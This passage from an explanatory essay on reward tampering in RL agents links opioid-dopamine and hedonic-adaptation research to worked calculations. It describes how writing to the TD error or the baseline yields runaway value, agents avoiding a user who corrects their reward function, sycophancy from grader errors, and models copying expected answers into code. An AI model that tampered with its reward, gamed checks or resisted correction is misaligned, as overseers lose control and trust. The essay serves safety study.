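In the first experiment, one tone predicted sugar water, another predicted an infusion of the short-acting opioid remifentanil, and a third predicted nothing. The 21 dopamine neurons in the comparison responded about equally to the sugar tone and the drug tone. Yet in a later test, the rats worked harder for the drug than for the sugar.

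In the second experiment, one cue predicted water and another predicted the same amount of water plus remifentanil, so the drug option was better by design. Five rats got the drug and six got saline instead. The rats with drug experience reacted faster and more accurately to the drug cue. Their neurons responded slightly more to that cue than to the water cue, but so did the neurons of rats that had never had the drug, so the drug can't explain the difference. The drug raised the neurons' response to both cues and to the water itself.

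One drug-exposed rat showed no special interest in the drug cue, and its neurons behaved more like those of the rats without drug experience. Lehmann and colleagues suggest that opioids increase the gain of the whole system, so that dopamine neurons respond more to everything rewarding in the place where the animal takes the drug. This counts against Redish's model, which predicts a selective increase, and against Dezfouli and colleagues' model, in which long drug use lowers the error for natural rewards. However, Dezfouli's model is about cocaine. Some studies in people and animals have also found weaker dopamine responses after drug use, possibly because they tested away from the drug or long after the last dose.

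The recordings have limits. Nearly all the rats were male, the researchers didn't swap which sounds went with which rewards, and activity in a neuron's body may not match the dopamine released at its far end. A small surge could also need more doses than these rats had to cause a runaway. But Lehmann and colleagues cite a result that is harder to explain away, from an experiment that comes about as close as animal research can to keeping δ high artificially. Rats that worked for direct stimulation of their dopamine neurons settled at a stable, less than maximal rate of pressing, although the stimulation kept releasing dopamine.

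### The same intervention in software

To reproduce the effect of the drug in Redish's model, an agent would need write access to the learning code, or to the memory that holds δ between its calculation and the update. Control of its sensors or its reward would not be enough.

Even then, most changes to δ wouldn't cause a runaway. In the lever room, with a reward of 10 per press, γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, the results for an agent that keeps pressing are:

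| Change to δ on each press | Where the lever's value goes |
|---|---|
| None | 100 |
| Add 1 | 110 |
| Double it | 100, about twice as fast |
| Delete negative errors | 100 |
| Delete negative errors, then add 1 | Up by 0.1 per press forever, once past 100 |
| Replace it with 1 | Up by 0.1 per press forever |

Adding 1 to δ has the same effect as adding 1 to the reward, so the agent would learn as if it had found a lever that gives more reward. Doubling δ only doubles the learning rate. The value grows without limit only if the tampering keeps δ positive however high the value gets.

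Policy-gradient learners use the advantage where TD learners use δ. An agent that replaced the advantage of every tampered output with +1 would keep reinforcing tampering even when all its outputs scored the same. Some developers use a similar method, the GRPO variant that gives every success an advantage of +1. The tampering agent's policy would become locked into tampering, but no quantity like the drug's value would have to grow forever, because a probability can't exceed 1 and the updates towards an output shrink as it becomes certain.

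A positive error that never fades can occur without anyone tampering with δ. In *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction*, a simulated learner still got a large positive error at its goal after many repetitions, with no drug term. It had learned a simplified description of its situation under one policy and couldn't revise it later, so its value estimates never matched the true ones. A developer who saw such an error would need to check the code that computes δ before concluding that the agent had tampered with it.

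A program would also lack most of what limits a drug in the body. It has no receptors that become less sensitive, so the surge stays at full size unless someone programs it to shrink. Redish describes models in which animals press for more of the drug only when its level drops, but an agent can rewrite a number in memory without waiting for it to wear off. The program also has no second pathway for punishment unless its designers build one.

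Rounding would eventually stop this kind of tampering from raising the value any further. Clipping δ to between −1 and 1, a common safeguard, wouldn't, because a steady error of 0.025 is already within that range. If the program stored the value from the one-step case as a standard 32-bit floating-point number, growth would stop at 65,536, where adding 0.0025 no longer changes the stored number. That would take more than 20 million doses, and by then an agent that chose in proportion to value would pick the competing reward of 3 about once in 22,000 choices.

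## Hedonic adaptation and rewards measured against a moving baseline

The idea that an agent would tire of its lever comes mostly from human life. Psychologists use the term hedonic adaptation for the way people's reported feelings about a change fade even though the change lasts. A pay rise, for example, feels good for a while, then ordinary, and people start wanting the next one. Apart from Redish's drug user with tolerance, the learners so far don't adapt like this, because the thousandth press of the lever still gives a reward of 10. An agent that adapted as people seem to would need a reward that shrinks as the agent gets used to it.

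### The treadmill and the lottery winners

In 1971 Brickman and Campbell applied a theory of perception to pleasure. The theory held that people judge a stimulus against an average of what they have met before, so someone who has lifted heavy boxes all day finds a medium one light. Brickman and Campbell proposed that people judge their circumstances the same way. Good fortune feels good only while it exceeds what a person is used to, and it also raises what the person is used to. Staying happy would therefore take constant new improvements, which they called a hedonic treadmill. A low baseline would make almost everything afterwards feel like an improvement, and Luhmann and Intelisano (2018), in *Hedonic Adaptation and the Set Point for Subjective Well-Being*, quote their conclusion that "the happiest adult is one who had a moderately unhappy childhood".

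In a famous 1978 study of hedonic adaptation, Brickman, Coates and Janoff-Bulman compared 22 lottery winners, 29 people paralysed in accidents, and 22 controls. The winners were not significantly happier than the controls. The accident victims were less happy, but their average happiness was still above the midpoint of the scale.

This is weak evidence for adaptation. With groups this small, the study could easily have missed a modest effect of winning. The researchers also questioned people only after the event, so nobody knows how happy the groups were beforehand. And the accident victims were still less happy than the controls. Diener, Lucas and Scollon (2006), in *Beyond the Hedonic Treadmill*, calculated the gap as 0.75 standard deviations. If happiness is normally distributed, the average victim was less happy than about three quarters of the controls.

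### Following the same people for years

Later studies asked the same people about their life satisfaction every year, before and after major events. The results depended heavily on the event. In the research that Diener and colleagues review, newly married Germans were more satisfied only briefly, while widows took about eight years to come close to their earlier level. People certified as fully disabled were 1.20 standard deviations less satisfied than before their disability, and showed very little recovery over an average of seven years. In a German sample followed for 17 years, life satisfaction changed significantly between the first five years and the last five for 24% of people, and by about two standard deviations or more for 9%.

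Clark, Diener and colleagues (2008), in *Lags and Leads in Life Satisfaction*, found more adaptation in the same German survey. They used over 130,000 yearly answers and compared each person's answers across years. People adapted completely to marriage, divorce, widowhood, the birth of a child and being laid off, but men showed little sign of adapting to unemployment. *Back to Baseline in Britain* (2012) reports much the same from 18 years of British data, again with unemployment as the exception.

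"Completely" is a little strong here, since the researchers could not reject complete adaptation but did not prove it. They had only 123 cases of widowed men. *Adaptation and the Set-Point Model of Subjective Well-Being* still lists divorce and the death of a spouse among the events that have lasting effects on well-being. Averages may also hide differences between people. *Reexamining Adaptation and the Set Point Model of Happiness*, by Lucas, Clark and colleagues, reports on more than 24,000 people followed for 15 years. On average, they moved back towards their baseline after marrying or losing a spouse, but individuals differed substantially.

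Even the unemployment exception may be specific to the period studied. In *Life Events and Life Satisfaction*, Krämer, Rohrer and colleagues (2025) used data on 40,121 Germans and 41,402 events. They modelled several kinds of event together, because moving in with a partner, marrying and having a child often follow one another closely. Krämer told Dolan (2024), in *Happiness and life events*, that unemployment caused "relatively small and transient decreases", and that these were larger in the 1990s and early 2000s, when more Germans were out of work.

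People adapt, but at very different speeds, and sometimes hardly at all. They also don't return to a neutral point. In one large international survey, 80% of respondents called themselves very or quite happy. A more basic limit for the question of tampering is that the studies measured how satisfied people were, not whether they would give up the change. Someone whose satisfaction has returned to its old level five years after the wedding may still want to be married.

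### Happiness as a prediction error

If people's expectations catch up with their circumstances, happiness may be a response to prediction errors. *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being* (Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues, 2014) tested this with 26 people who made 150 choices between a guaranteed amount of money and a gamble. Every two or three choices, they rated how happy they were at that moment. Their money grew from £20 to an average of £28.51, while their happiness went from 60 to 54 on a 100-point scale, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

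Their ratings depended on the guaranteed amounts they had recently taken, the average value of the gambles they had recently chosen, and most of all the difference between what those gambles paid and their average value. Together these explained about 47% of the variation in a typical person's ratings. The effect of an event faded quickly, so winning a pound five choices ago had only 8% of the effect of winning it just now. The same pattern appeared in 18,420 people who played a shorter version on their phones.

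The expectation itself also raised happiness, even in a version of the game that hid half of the outcomes. This fits TD learning, because a positive error occurs both when a good offer appears and when it pays more than expected.

A later experiment fits less well. Blain and Rutledge (2020), in *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, had 75 people bet on one of two racing cars. The screen showed how many points each car would earn if it won, and the players had to learn which car was more likely to win. When a car with an 80% chance of winning wins, the reward prediction error is 2 points if 10 were at stake and 20 points if 100 were, but the surprise about winning is 0.2 either way. Happiness followed the surprise about winning more closely than the error in points. A model based on the surprise explained 50% of the variation in happiness when the odds were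 stable and 44% when they kept switching, compared with 38% and 39% for a model based on the error in points.

A TD error should grow with the stakes, so this result counts against treating momentary happiness as a TD error. The title's claim that happiness depends on learning is less certain. A model that only weighted wins and losses separately explained about as much as the best model with learned probabilities (57% versus 58% when the odds were stable, and 63% versus 62% when they switched).

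Daswani and Leike (2015), in *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, had already gone further and defined an agent's happiness as its TD error, setting aside whether the agent feels anything. On their view, reward corresponds to pleasure. If reward were happiness, adding 5 to every reward would make the agent far happier without changing any decision it faces. Their definition also offers an explanation of the treadmill. They prove that expected happiness is zero for an agent that knows its world, so a person who has learned what to expect from a new life should return to zero too.

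The definition has several problems, some of which they raise themselves:

- It fits the data no better than reward does. On the phone game, its average correlation with people's ratings was 0.56, compared with 0.59 for a running total of reward. Daswani and Leike call the test inconclusive, because expected rewards in the game were close to zero and so errors and rewards nearly coincided.
- It doesn't explain why people have different baselines, or why most of them are above neutral.
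- Two agents that behave identically can differ in happiness. Suppose two agents in the lever room both work one step in 20 because they explore. The Q-learner expects 100 at every step, so each shift gives an error of 1 + 90 − 100 = −9, and its happiness averages −0.45. SARSA's expectations already allow for the shifts, so its happiness averages zero.
- An agent could be happy forever by refusing to learn. If it fixed its expectation at 0, every press of the lever would give an error of 10.

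Daswani and Leike point out that an agent that maximized its own happiness in this sense would no longer be a reinforcement learner. So even if their definition is right and an agent with a familiar lever is neither happy nor unhappy, the agent could still keep pressing it.

### A baseline in the error or in the reward

The argument that agents will get bored because humans adapt confuses two places where a baseline can appear. In the TD error δ, the baseline is the agent's expectation, which doesn't depend on what the agent does next. Subtracting it therefore leaves a press 9 better than a shift, just as subtracting an advantage baseline in a policy-gradient method doesn't change which outputs score highest.

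If the designers subtract an expectation from the reward itself, the learner maximizes a different quantity. Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, tested agents of this kind. They built Q-learners whose reward was a weighted sum of three parts:

- the raw reward, r
- an expectation part, r − Q, where Q is the value the agent already gives to the action
- a comparison part, r − ρ, where ρ is an aspiration level that the designers choose

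Suppose the reward is r − Q alone. The learner then subtracts Q twice, once inside the reward and once in the usual prediction error, and its values settle where

Q = r + γV(next) − Q, or Q = ½[r + γV(next)]

The halving compounds at every step, so with the γ of 0.99 that Dubey and colleagues used, a reward loses about half its weight for each step of delay instead of 1%. An ordinary learner prefers a reward of 3 in two steps to a reward of 1 now, because it values the later reward at 3 × 0.99², or 2.94. The learner with the expectation part values the later reward at only 3 × 0.495², or 0.74, so it takes the 1. The baseline changes the agent's choice here by making the agent impatient rather than bored.

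The aspiration level is more benign. In a task that never ends, subtracting the same ρ from every reward lowers every value by ρ/(1 − γ), so the ranking of actions stays the same. The subtraction does change the course of the agent's learning.

### Dissatisfied agents that learn faster

Dubey and colleagues wanted to know why evolution would have given people a reward system that leaves them dissatisfied. Their agents moved around a grid of 7 by 7 squares with food worth 1 in one square and a few squares to avoid. A search over 1,330 combinations of weights, along with different aspiration levels, found the agents that collected the most food. The averages over 100 grids were:

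| Setting | Raw reward only | Expectation only | Comparison only | Expectation and comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food stays put, agent may stay with it | 1,322 | 1,447 | 2,097 | 2,067 |
| Agent moves to a random square after eating | 383 | 385 | 772 | 757 |
| Food moves every 1,250 steps | 840 | 1,483 | 2,669 | 2,846 |

Comparing rewards with an aspiration level helps because it makes the agent explore. All values start at 0. An agent with an aspiration of 0.95 gets −0.95 for visiting an empty square, so it then values that square less than any it hasn't tried. An agent with the raw reward gets 0, so it is as likely to return to that square as to try a new one.

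Subtracting an aspiration and an expectation also helps when the food moves, because both subtractions keep the food's value low. A square that gives 1 at every step has a value of 100 for an agent that learns from raw reward, 5 for an agent that subtracts an aspiration of 0.95, and 1.04 for an agent that also subtracts its expectation. When the food is gone, a visit to the square gives 0 to the raw-reward agent and about −2 to the agent with both subtractions. The raw-reward agent, which has the higher value to unlearn, stays at the empty square much longer, like the Q-learner that pressed a dead lever 230 times.

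These results suggest that habituation would shorten tampering after the lever failed, but not that it would end tampering while the lever still worked. When the food stayed in one place, the comparison agent found it quickly and stayed there for the rest of its life, with a felt reward of about 0.05 per step.

High aspirations do produce something like a restless search. Suppose the agent in the lever room has an aspiration of 12, while the lever gives only 10. Its first press gives 10 − 12 = −2, the lever's value falls to −0.2, and anything the agent hasn't tried now looks better. If the room contains a second, stronger lever, the agent will find it sooner than an agent satisfied with the first lever would. But if the room contains only the lever and the task, the lever's value falls toward −20 and the task's toward −29, so the agent ends up at the lever anyway. The search stops once the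 agent has tried everything, which could take very long in a large environment.

In one experiment, the agent temporarily avoided its reward. Each meal returned it to the start of a short corridor, and its aspiration was three times the best level. The agent passed the start so often that it gave the start a very low value and began to avoid the food that would send it back there. It had recovered by the 100th step, which is what one would expect if a fixed aspiration changes how the agent learns but not which policy is best.

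The result most like a hedonic treadmill came from a task in which agents chose among ten options whose average payoffs drifted at random. The best agent had an aspiration that started at 1.5 and rose by 0.005 at each of 5,000 steps. It collected 34,609 on average, compared with 32,220 for an agent with the raw reward and 30,880 for one with a fixed aspiration. By the end its aspiration was 26.5, although it had earned an average of only about 6.9 per step, so its felt reward kept falling while it outperformed the others. When the ten options were nearly equal, comparison made the agents dissatisfied without earning them any extra reward.

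Dubey and colleagues treat the felt reward as the agent's happiness, which they admit is a simplification. More importantly, the designers set every aspiration. Dubey and colleagues say they did not study agents that control their own happiness, which is the case that matters for tampering.

### A baseline that follows the signal

Suppose an agent controls a signal, x, and its reward is the amount by which x exceeds a baseline, b. The baseline moves a tenth of the way towards the signal at each step:

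reward = x − b

b ← b + 0.1(x − b)

Frederick and Loewenstein's 1999 model of human adaptation, which Luhmann and Intelisano describe, updates its baseline by the same rule. It also has a constant for things that always feel good and an S-shaped response to the gap between the stimulus and the baseline, both of which this version leaves out.

If the baseline b starts at 0 and the agent holds the signal at 10, its reward is 10, then 9, then 8.1, and eventually almost nothing. To keep getting a reward of 1, it has to hold the signal 1 above the baseline. The baseline then rises by 0.1 per step, so the signal has to rise from 1 to 1.1 to 1.2 and so on, reaching 101 after 1,000 steps. This seems to show that an agent that gets used to its reward has to keep raising the signal.

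But the agent maximizes a total, not a steady feeling, and the total behaves differently. The second equation can be turned round to give the reward for a step:

x − b = (new b − old b)/0.1

When these are added up, each baseline in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and they cancel. What remains is

total reward = (final b − initial b)/0.1

The path makes no difference. Take a program whose largest number is 10¹⁶. An agent that raises its signal by 0.1 per step gets a reward of 1 at each of 10¹⁷ steps. An agent that jumps straight to the maximum gets 10¹⁶ at once, and after 350 steps it is getting less than 1. Both totals approach 10¹⁷. (Metoyer's agent, whose reward is the fall in its needs, faces a similar limit for the same reason.)

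Discounting breaks the tie, and it favours the jump. With γ = 0.9, an extra unit of signal adds 1 to the reward now but raises the baseline by 0.1 at the next step, 0.09 at the one after, and so on. Discounted, those later losses come to 0.47, which leaves 0.53. The same markdown applies to every unit of signal at every step, so

discounted reward = 0.53 × discounted signal − 5.3 × initial b

In this version, the agent can't change its initial baseline, so it ranks its plans exactly as an agent without habituation would, but by smaller margins. The lever beats a shift of work by 4.7 instead of 9. If the signal has a ceiling, the best plan is to hold it there forever, even though the reward fades to zero.

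Taking a break from the maximum signal doesn't increase the agent's return. Suppose the ceiling is 10 and the baseline has reached it, so each step gives a reward of 0. If the agent lets the signal drop to 0 for one step, it gets −10 and the baseline falls to 9. Returning to the ceiling then gives 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on. Without discounting, these rewards add up to 10 and offset the loss. With γ = 0.9, they add up to only 4.7, so the break lowers the agent's discounted return by 5.3.

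This depends on the reward being proportional to the gap. Frederick and Loewenstein's S-shaped curve flattens out for large gaps, so many small gains can outweigh one big loss. If the size of the reward is the square root of the size of the gap, the break loses 3.2 and brings back 6.2, and cycles of abstaining and bingeing increase total reward. Counting losses double is just enough to cancel that increase. People's responses in Rutledge and colleagues' phone game were close to proportional, and losses counted 1.7 times as much as gains, according to figures that Daswani and Leike use. Breaks would then lower total reward, though small bets in a game may be weak evidence of how people adapt to anything that lasts.

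The calculation also assumes that the agent takes the rising baseline into account. A simple Q-learner with one entry per action can't, because its table doesn't include b. Suppose it is used to the task, so that b is 1 and the values of both actions are 0, and it starts pressing a lever that gives a signal of 10. The lever's value climbs to about 7.1 by the 25th press and then sinks back towards 0. The agent still goes on pressing, because b has risen to nearly 10 and a shift of work now gives about 1 − 10 = −9, which is worse than pressing the lever. An observer who saw only the lever's falling value might well mistake this for boredom.

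### Habituation that would change the outcome

An agent loses interest in the lever only if its response to the lever weakens relative to its response to other things. Frederick and Loewenstein distinguish a shift in the baseline from desensitization, in which the response itself weakens. If each press permanently took 1% off the lever's reward and the task's reward stayed at 1, the lever would be the better choice for 230 presses, and the task would be better after that. If the task's reward weakened at the same rate, the agent would never switch, so knowing that the agent gets used to the lever isn't enough to predict that tampering will stop.

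An agent can escalate only if it can raise the ceiling on its signal or reset its baseline. An agent at a signal of 10 that can move to 11 will do so, because the move is worth 5.3. Habituation doesn't make the agent more likely to escalate, because it reduces the value of escalating and of every alternative by the same proportion. If raising the signal takes one step with no signal, the new signal must exceed 11.1 to be worthwhile, the same threshold as for the ordinary Q-learner with a second lever.

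Only a habituating agent has a use for resetting its baseline. Suppose it can spend one step without signal to set b from 10 back to 0. That step gives −10, but afterwards the old signal of 10 is measured against a baseline of 0, which has a present value of 47. The agent gains 37, whereas abstaining for that step without a reset would have left it 5.3 worse off. It would reset again once the baseline had risen. Brickman and Campbell's advice that happy adults occasionally recall an unhappy childhood is a mild human version of this.

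An agent that could write any number into the baseline b would set it far below 0. With b at −10¹⁶ and the signal still at 10, its reward, the signal minus b, would be about 10¹⁶. A ceiling on the signal would not prevent this, so designers who build habituation into a reward would also have to limit the difference and keep the baseline where the agent can't write to it.

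## Whether learning from prediction errors leads an agent into tampering at all

The agent in the lever room pressed its lever from the start, and nothing so far explains why an agent would begin tampering. It could tamper by chance while trying things out, get more reward and do it again. Or it could foresee that tampering would bring more reward and choose it for that reason.

An agent can stumble into tampering by trial and error, without understanding what it is doing. Africa and Ting mention a robotic gripper that learned to place itself between a camera and an object, so that it seemed to have grasped the object. To choose tampering in advance, an agent must be able to predict what its actions will do, have some concept of its own reward, and prefer plans that increase it. Researchers disagree about whether learning from prediction errors would produce that preference.

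### How an agent could come to want reward

Steven Byrnes studies the safety of future AI that would learn the way the brain does. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* (2021), he argues that such an agent would make plans, but generally not with the aim of maximizing its reward. His argument runs as follows:

1. The agent can't look up the reward that an imagined plan would bring. It has to rely on values it learned from rewards it actually received.
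2. Those values attach to concepts in its model of the world, such as candy or a finished task. The reward signal may be one of these concepts, but the agent seeks it only if it has gained value too.
3. When a prediction error occurs, the learning algorithm gives the credit to whatever the agent is thinking about at that moment.
4. If the credit goes mainly to things that come just before the error, the reward signal itself is a poor candidate.
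5. Once the agent's existing concepts predict its rewards well, the errors disappear, and concepts it learns later get no credit.

Byrnes calls the last step "finders keepers". A child learns that eating candy predicts a reward, and years later learns that certain brain signals predict the same reward. By then candy already predicts the reward, so there is no prediction error left, and the new knowledge doesn't make the brain signals attractive. This is the blocking effect from the monkey experiments.

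The argument doesn't rule out a desire for reward, because the agent will sometimes be thinking about the reward signal when a prediction error occurs, and the signal will then get some of the credit. Byrnes therefore distinguishes a weak wireheading drive, where the agent wants more reward if all else is equal, from a strong one, where it cares only about reward. He thinks almost all people have only the weak drive, because food, friendship and much else got credit too, and he expects the same of AI. He says only that a robot "might or might not want to" grab the remote control that delivers its reward.

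The third and fourth steps are guesses about an algorithm that nobody has built. They don't describe a table-based Q-learner, which has no thoughts to assign credit to and only updates the entry for the action it just took.

### When the reward and the task come apart

Blocking keeps the credit with the task only while the task predicts the reward correctly. Suppose a learner predicts reward by adding the weights of two concepts, as in the blocking example, with a weight of 1 on "the task is done" and 0 on "the grader approves". On ordinary shifts, the weight on approval stays at 0.

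Then the grader mistakenly approves a shift in which the agent didn't do the task. The learner predicts 0 and receives 1, so with α = 0.1 the weight of approval rises to 0.1. On the ordinary shifts that follow, the prediction is slightly too high, and both weights fall until they add up to 1 again, at 0.95 for the task and 0.05 for approval. After 14 such mistakes, approval has more than half the weight. If the mistakes continue, approval ends up with nearly all the weight.

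Byrnes considers this problem in *Self-dialogue: Do behaviorist rewards make scheming AGIs?* (2025), a debate between an optimist and a pessimist who both speak for him. The pessimist says that human graders make errors, so the agent will see many cases where reward and helpfulness differ, and it will become more attracted to whatever actually produces the reward and less attracted to everything else. The optimist answers that this would make the agent a sycophant. The example with two concepts fits either description, since the learner comes to value approval, which is one step closer to the reward than the task is but isn't the reward itself.

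The dialogue also includes a thought experiment about timing. Someone secretly puts a device in your brain's reward system and triggers it whenever you look at wispy clouds. You would come to like looking at them, and finding out about the device wouldn't immediately change that. But the optimist concedes that if an agent can see a person press a button before each reward, it will probably want to take the button. So timing may keep an agent from wanting the reward signal itself, but not from wanting to control whatever triggers it.

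The pessimist also backs away from an initial claim that an agent that had explored everything would want only reward, conceding that if recharging batteries is the best way to get reward, the agent may simply value recharging batteries. Its behaviour would look the same in either case, so Watkins and Dayan's convergence theorem is of limited use here, since it covers what the learner does and not why. However, both sides agree that if the agent had explored tampering, it would keep tampering.

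### Turner's argument and its critics

Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion for a different kind of learner. Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. He argues that reinforcement learning won't usually produce such an agent, because reward only strengthens the computations that led to it.

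Turner's example is a robot that gets a reward for putting trash in a can. While it works, its network is processing trash and cans, so the reward reinforces that processing. Later the robot learns that a button triggers the reward. Pressing the button would make it press the button more often, but its training has never reinforced choosing an action for that reason. He also expects a robot that cares about clearing trash to foresee that pressing the button would change its priorities, and so not to press it.

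Turner argues that even if training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, they may not care only about reward. Evolution selected for passing on genes, yet people don't care only about that. Training also selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies the reward, such as reaching the trash can.

Critics have raised several objections:

- Some agents do plan by searching for actions with high predicted reward, and for them it seems fair to call reward the target. Turner added a note in 2023 that limits the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods such as PPO.
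- One commenter objected that the title runs together two targets, that of the learning algorithm and that of the policy it produces. A policy-gradient update does push towards higher expected reward, even if the resulting policy contains no idea of reward.
- *Two notions of a goal* points out that learning and acting are separate only in an agent whose training has stopped. In one that keeps learning, as people do, both happen at once.
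- Language models have read about reward before reinforcement learning begins. Turner conceded in 2025 that he had missed this in 2022, and that training may well reinforce thoughts about reward.

The last objection seems the most serious for current systems, though it shows only that a desire for reward could form. A language model that copies the expected answers into its code might be seeking the reward or might just have learned that copying works, so this kind of cheating doesn't show that language models already optimize reward, as some critics say it does. Even clear evidence about language models might not settle Byrnes's argument, because in *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (2026) he describes them as so different from brain-like learners that results for one don't carry over to the other.

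Motive matters less once an agent has found the lever. The Q-learner in the lever room has no concept of reward, only a table with an entry for each action, yet it chooses the lever over its task. Turner defines a reward optimizer by this kind of choice.

### One accidental press

Suppose the agent in the lever room has only worked, so it values working at 10 and makes no prediction errors. Then it knocks the lever by accident and gets a reward of 10. For a Q-learner that valued the lever at 0, the prediction error is 10 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 19.

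Blocking can't protect the agent here, because nothing it had already learned predicted this reward. Turner's argument doesn't apply either, since the agent has now pressed the button and the reward reinforces pressing it. He accepts this and advises keeping the button away from an AI until it can model what pressing would do to it.

But a single surprise may not be enough. With a learning rate of 0.1, the press raises the lever's value to only 1.9, so a greedy agent goes back to work and never presses again. The lever's value still passes 10 on the eighth press, but now every press has to be an accident. How long that takes depends on the size of the reward and on the exploration rate, ε:

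| Lever's reward | Accidental presses needed | Average steps, ε = 0.1 | Average steps, ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 38 | 760 | 76,000 |
| 10 | 8 | 160 | 16,000 |
| 50 | 2 | 40 | 4,000 |
| 100 | 1 | 20 | 2,000 |

A single press is enough to make the agent prefer the lever to working if the lever's reward is above 91. But a positive first error doesn't always lead to this preference. A lever that gave no reward would still produce a first error of 9, because the agent had valued pressing at 0 and can go back to work afterwards. That lever's value could never rise above 9, so the agent would keep working.

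The agent's starting estimate also matters. If the lever resembles other things that have produced reward, an agent that generalizes might value it at 9.5 before touching it, and one press would then raise its value to 10.45. Many deep reinforcement learning agents also learn repeatedly from stored experiences, and eight updates on one stored press would change the lever's value as much as eight accidental presses.

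A policy-gradient learner, the kind Turner has in mind, can change faster. Suppose it keeps a score for each of the two actions, turns the scores into probabilities, and counts only immediate reward. It presses the lever 1% of the time, its baseline stays at 1, and its step size is 0.1. The first press has an advantage of 9 and raises the probability of pressing to 5.7%. The second raises it to 25% and the third to 56%. Those three presses take about 120 steps on average. Working has an advantage of 0, so it doesn't pull the probability back down. The learner doesn't have to think about reward for this to happen, but it does have to press the lever a first time, which would take a million steps on average if the probability started at one in a million.

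An accidental lever press can also create the desire for reward that finders keepers had prevented. The learner that adds up weights could have the concept "my reward counter goes up" in place of the grader's approval. The counter has always gone up when tasks were finished, so finders keepers has left this concept with a weight of 0. If the agent is thinking of both the lever and the counter when the reward of 10 arrives, the error is 10 and each gains a weight of 1. Over later shifts, the weights of the task and the counter fall to 0.5 each. The single press has still given the reward signal a weight that years of ordinary work would not have. If Byrnes is right about timing, the counter may come to mind too late to get any credit, and the lever gets it all. The agent then wants only the lever, which is still a problem for its designers.

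### Avoiding the first press, and the last

An agent that can foresee the effect of a first press might decide against it. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes calls this deliberate incomplete exploration. He gives the example that he has never smoked, because he doesn't want to become someone who craves cigarettes. He adds that an AI might protect its desires more directly, for instance by changing its own learning rate.

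An agent that explores at random can't reliably avoid the lever. With ε = 0.1 and two actions, it has about a 0.6% chance of going 100 steps without touching it. To avoid the lever, an agent must understand how it learns, control which actions it tries, and have a goal that using the lever would undermine.

Byrnes expects such restraint because he thinks an agent judges a change to itself by its current values. In *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like model-based RL AGI* (2023), he gives the example of someone who loves the moon and hears that a villain plans to blow it up. That person wouldn't choose to believe that a paper circle on the ceiling is the moon. A commenter replied that "humans fail at this all the time", which seems fair, since many people have tried cigarettes knowing they might become addicted.

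TD learning also works against this restraint. As Byrnes describes it in *Perils*, the process keeps pulling the agent's desires towards whatever the reward function actually rewards, including what it rewards by mistake. If the agent locks in its desires, the outcome depends on what it happened to learn first, which makes it hard to predict. His *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) starts from a darker scenario than his 2021 essay did, with a brain-like AI ruthlessly optimizing its reward function "or at least something vaguely related". He assumes this scenario to ask what could be done about it, so it isn't new evidence that an agent would choose to tamper.

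Once the agent has come to prefer the lever, the mechanisms that kept it away begin to keep it there, and blocking protects the lever instead of the task. An agent that judges plans by its current values would see removing the lever as a drop in value from 100 to 10, and might avoid any experience that could weaken its preference for the lever. Timing matters a lot even for the simple Q-learner, which can't foresee anything. If its designers disconnect the lever after seven accidental presses, it is still doing the task and continues to do it. If they wait until the lever's value has reached 100, it presses the disconnected lever 230 times without reward before it stops.

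## What a planning agent does once its reward is at the maximum

A planning agent predicts the consequences of its actions, so it can foresee what a lever would do before touching it, and that someone might later take the lever away. Formal work on such agents therefore treats tampering as a choice between known options. It is fairly easy to explain why a reward maximiser would choose to tamper, but less obvious what it would do afterwards, when its reward can't go any higher.

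### Drawing the incentive to tamper

Everitt and colleagues analyse the choice with causal influence diagrams, in which squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the rewards it maximises, and circles for everything else. A solid arrow means one thing can affect another, and a dotted arrow into a square shows what the agent knows when it decides.

An agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event would increase its observed reward. In the diagram, this requires a chain of arrows from a decision, through the event, to a reward. If no such chain passes through tampering, the agent has no motive to tamper, but a chain doesn't establish that motive, because an arrow only means that an effect is possible.

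In an ordinary task, an agent's actions affect its reward only by changing the state of the world. If the agent can also influence its reward function, its actions can affect the reward that way too. This is why Everitt and colleagues claim that a standard reinforcement learning agent "may" have an instrumental goal to tamper with its reward function.

Everitt and colleagues use a rocks-and-diamonds gridworld in which the reward function starts out wrong and rewards rocks. Some floor tiles flip the rewards for rocks and diamonds, and a user on another tile corrects the reward function when the agent comes by. They count it as tampering if the agent uses the flipping tiles, and also if it avoids the user, because the designers were relying on the correction.

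Their exception is a reward function that already gives every state the maximum. Such a function removes the motive for further tampering only if it is sure to stay in place. If the user might later restore the old function, an agent that maximises observed reward would lose reward, so it still has a reason to stop the user.

### Judging the future by today's reward function

Everitt and colleagues trace one remedy to Schmidhuber's 2007 work on agents that could rewrite their own code. The agent scores its predicted future with its current reward function, even if that future includes a different one. At time k, a standard agent maximises the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₜ), where Sₜ is the state and Θₜ is the reward function at time t, whereas a current-reward-function agent maximises the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₖ).

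Suppose the current reward function gives 1 for a shift of work and 0 for idling, and γ is 0.9. The agent could flip a switch that raises the reward for everything to 10, after which it would idle. A standard agent values flipping the switch and idling at about 100, compared with 10 for working. A current-reward-function agent values the same future at 0, so it doesn't flip the switch.

This design has two versions, which differ in how the agent predicts its own behaviour. A TI-considering agent (TI stands for time-inconsistency, a change of plan partway through) predicts that a different reward function would change its later actions, so it protects the function it has. In the gridworld, it starts with the faulty function, avoids the user and gathers rocks. A TI-ignoring agent plans as if its current function will control all its future actions. It has no reason to avoid the user or touch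 the parameter tiles, so the user corrects the function and the agent gathers diamonds.

These results assume that the score depends only on the state of the world and that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other people could read the function, for instance, the agent might change it to convince them that it would cooperate. For the TI-considering agent, the results also assume that the function carries no information about what will happen next.

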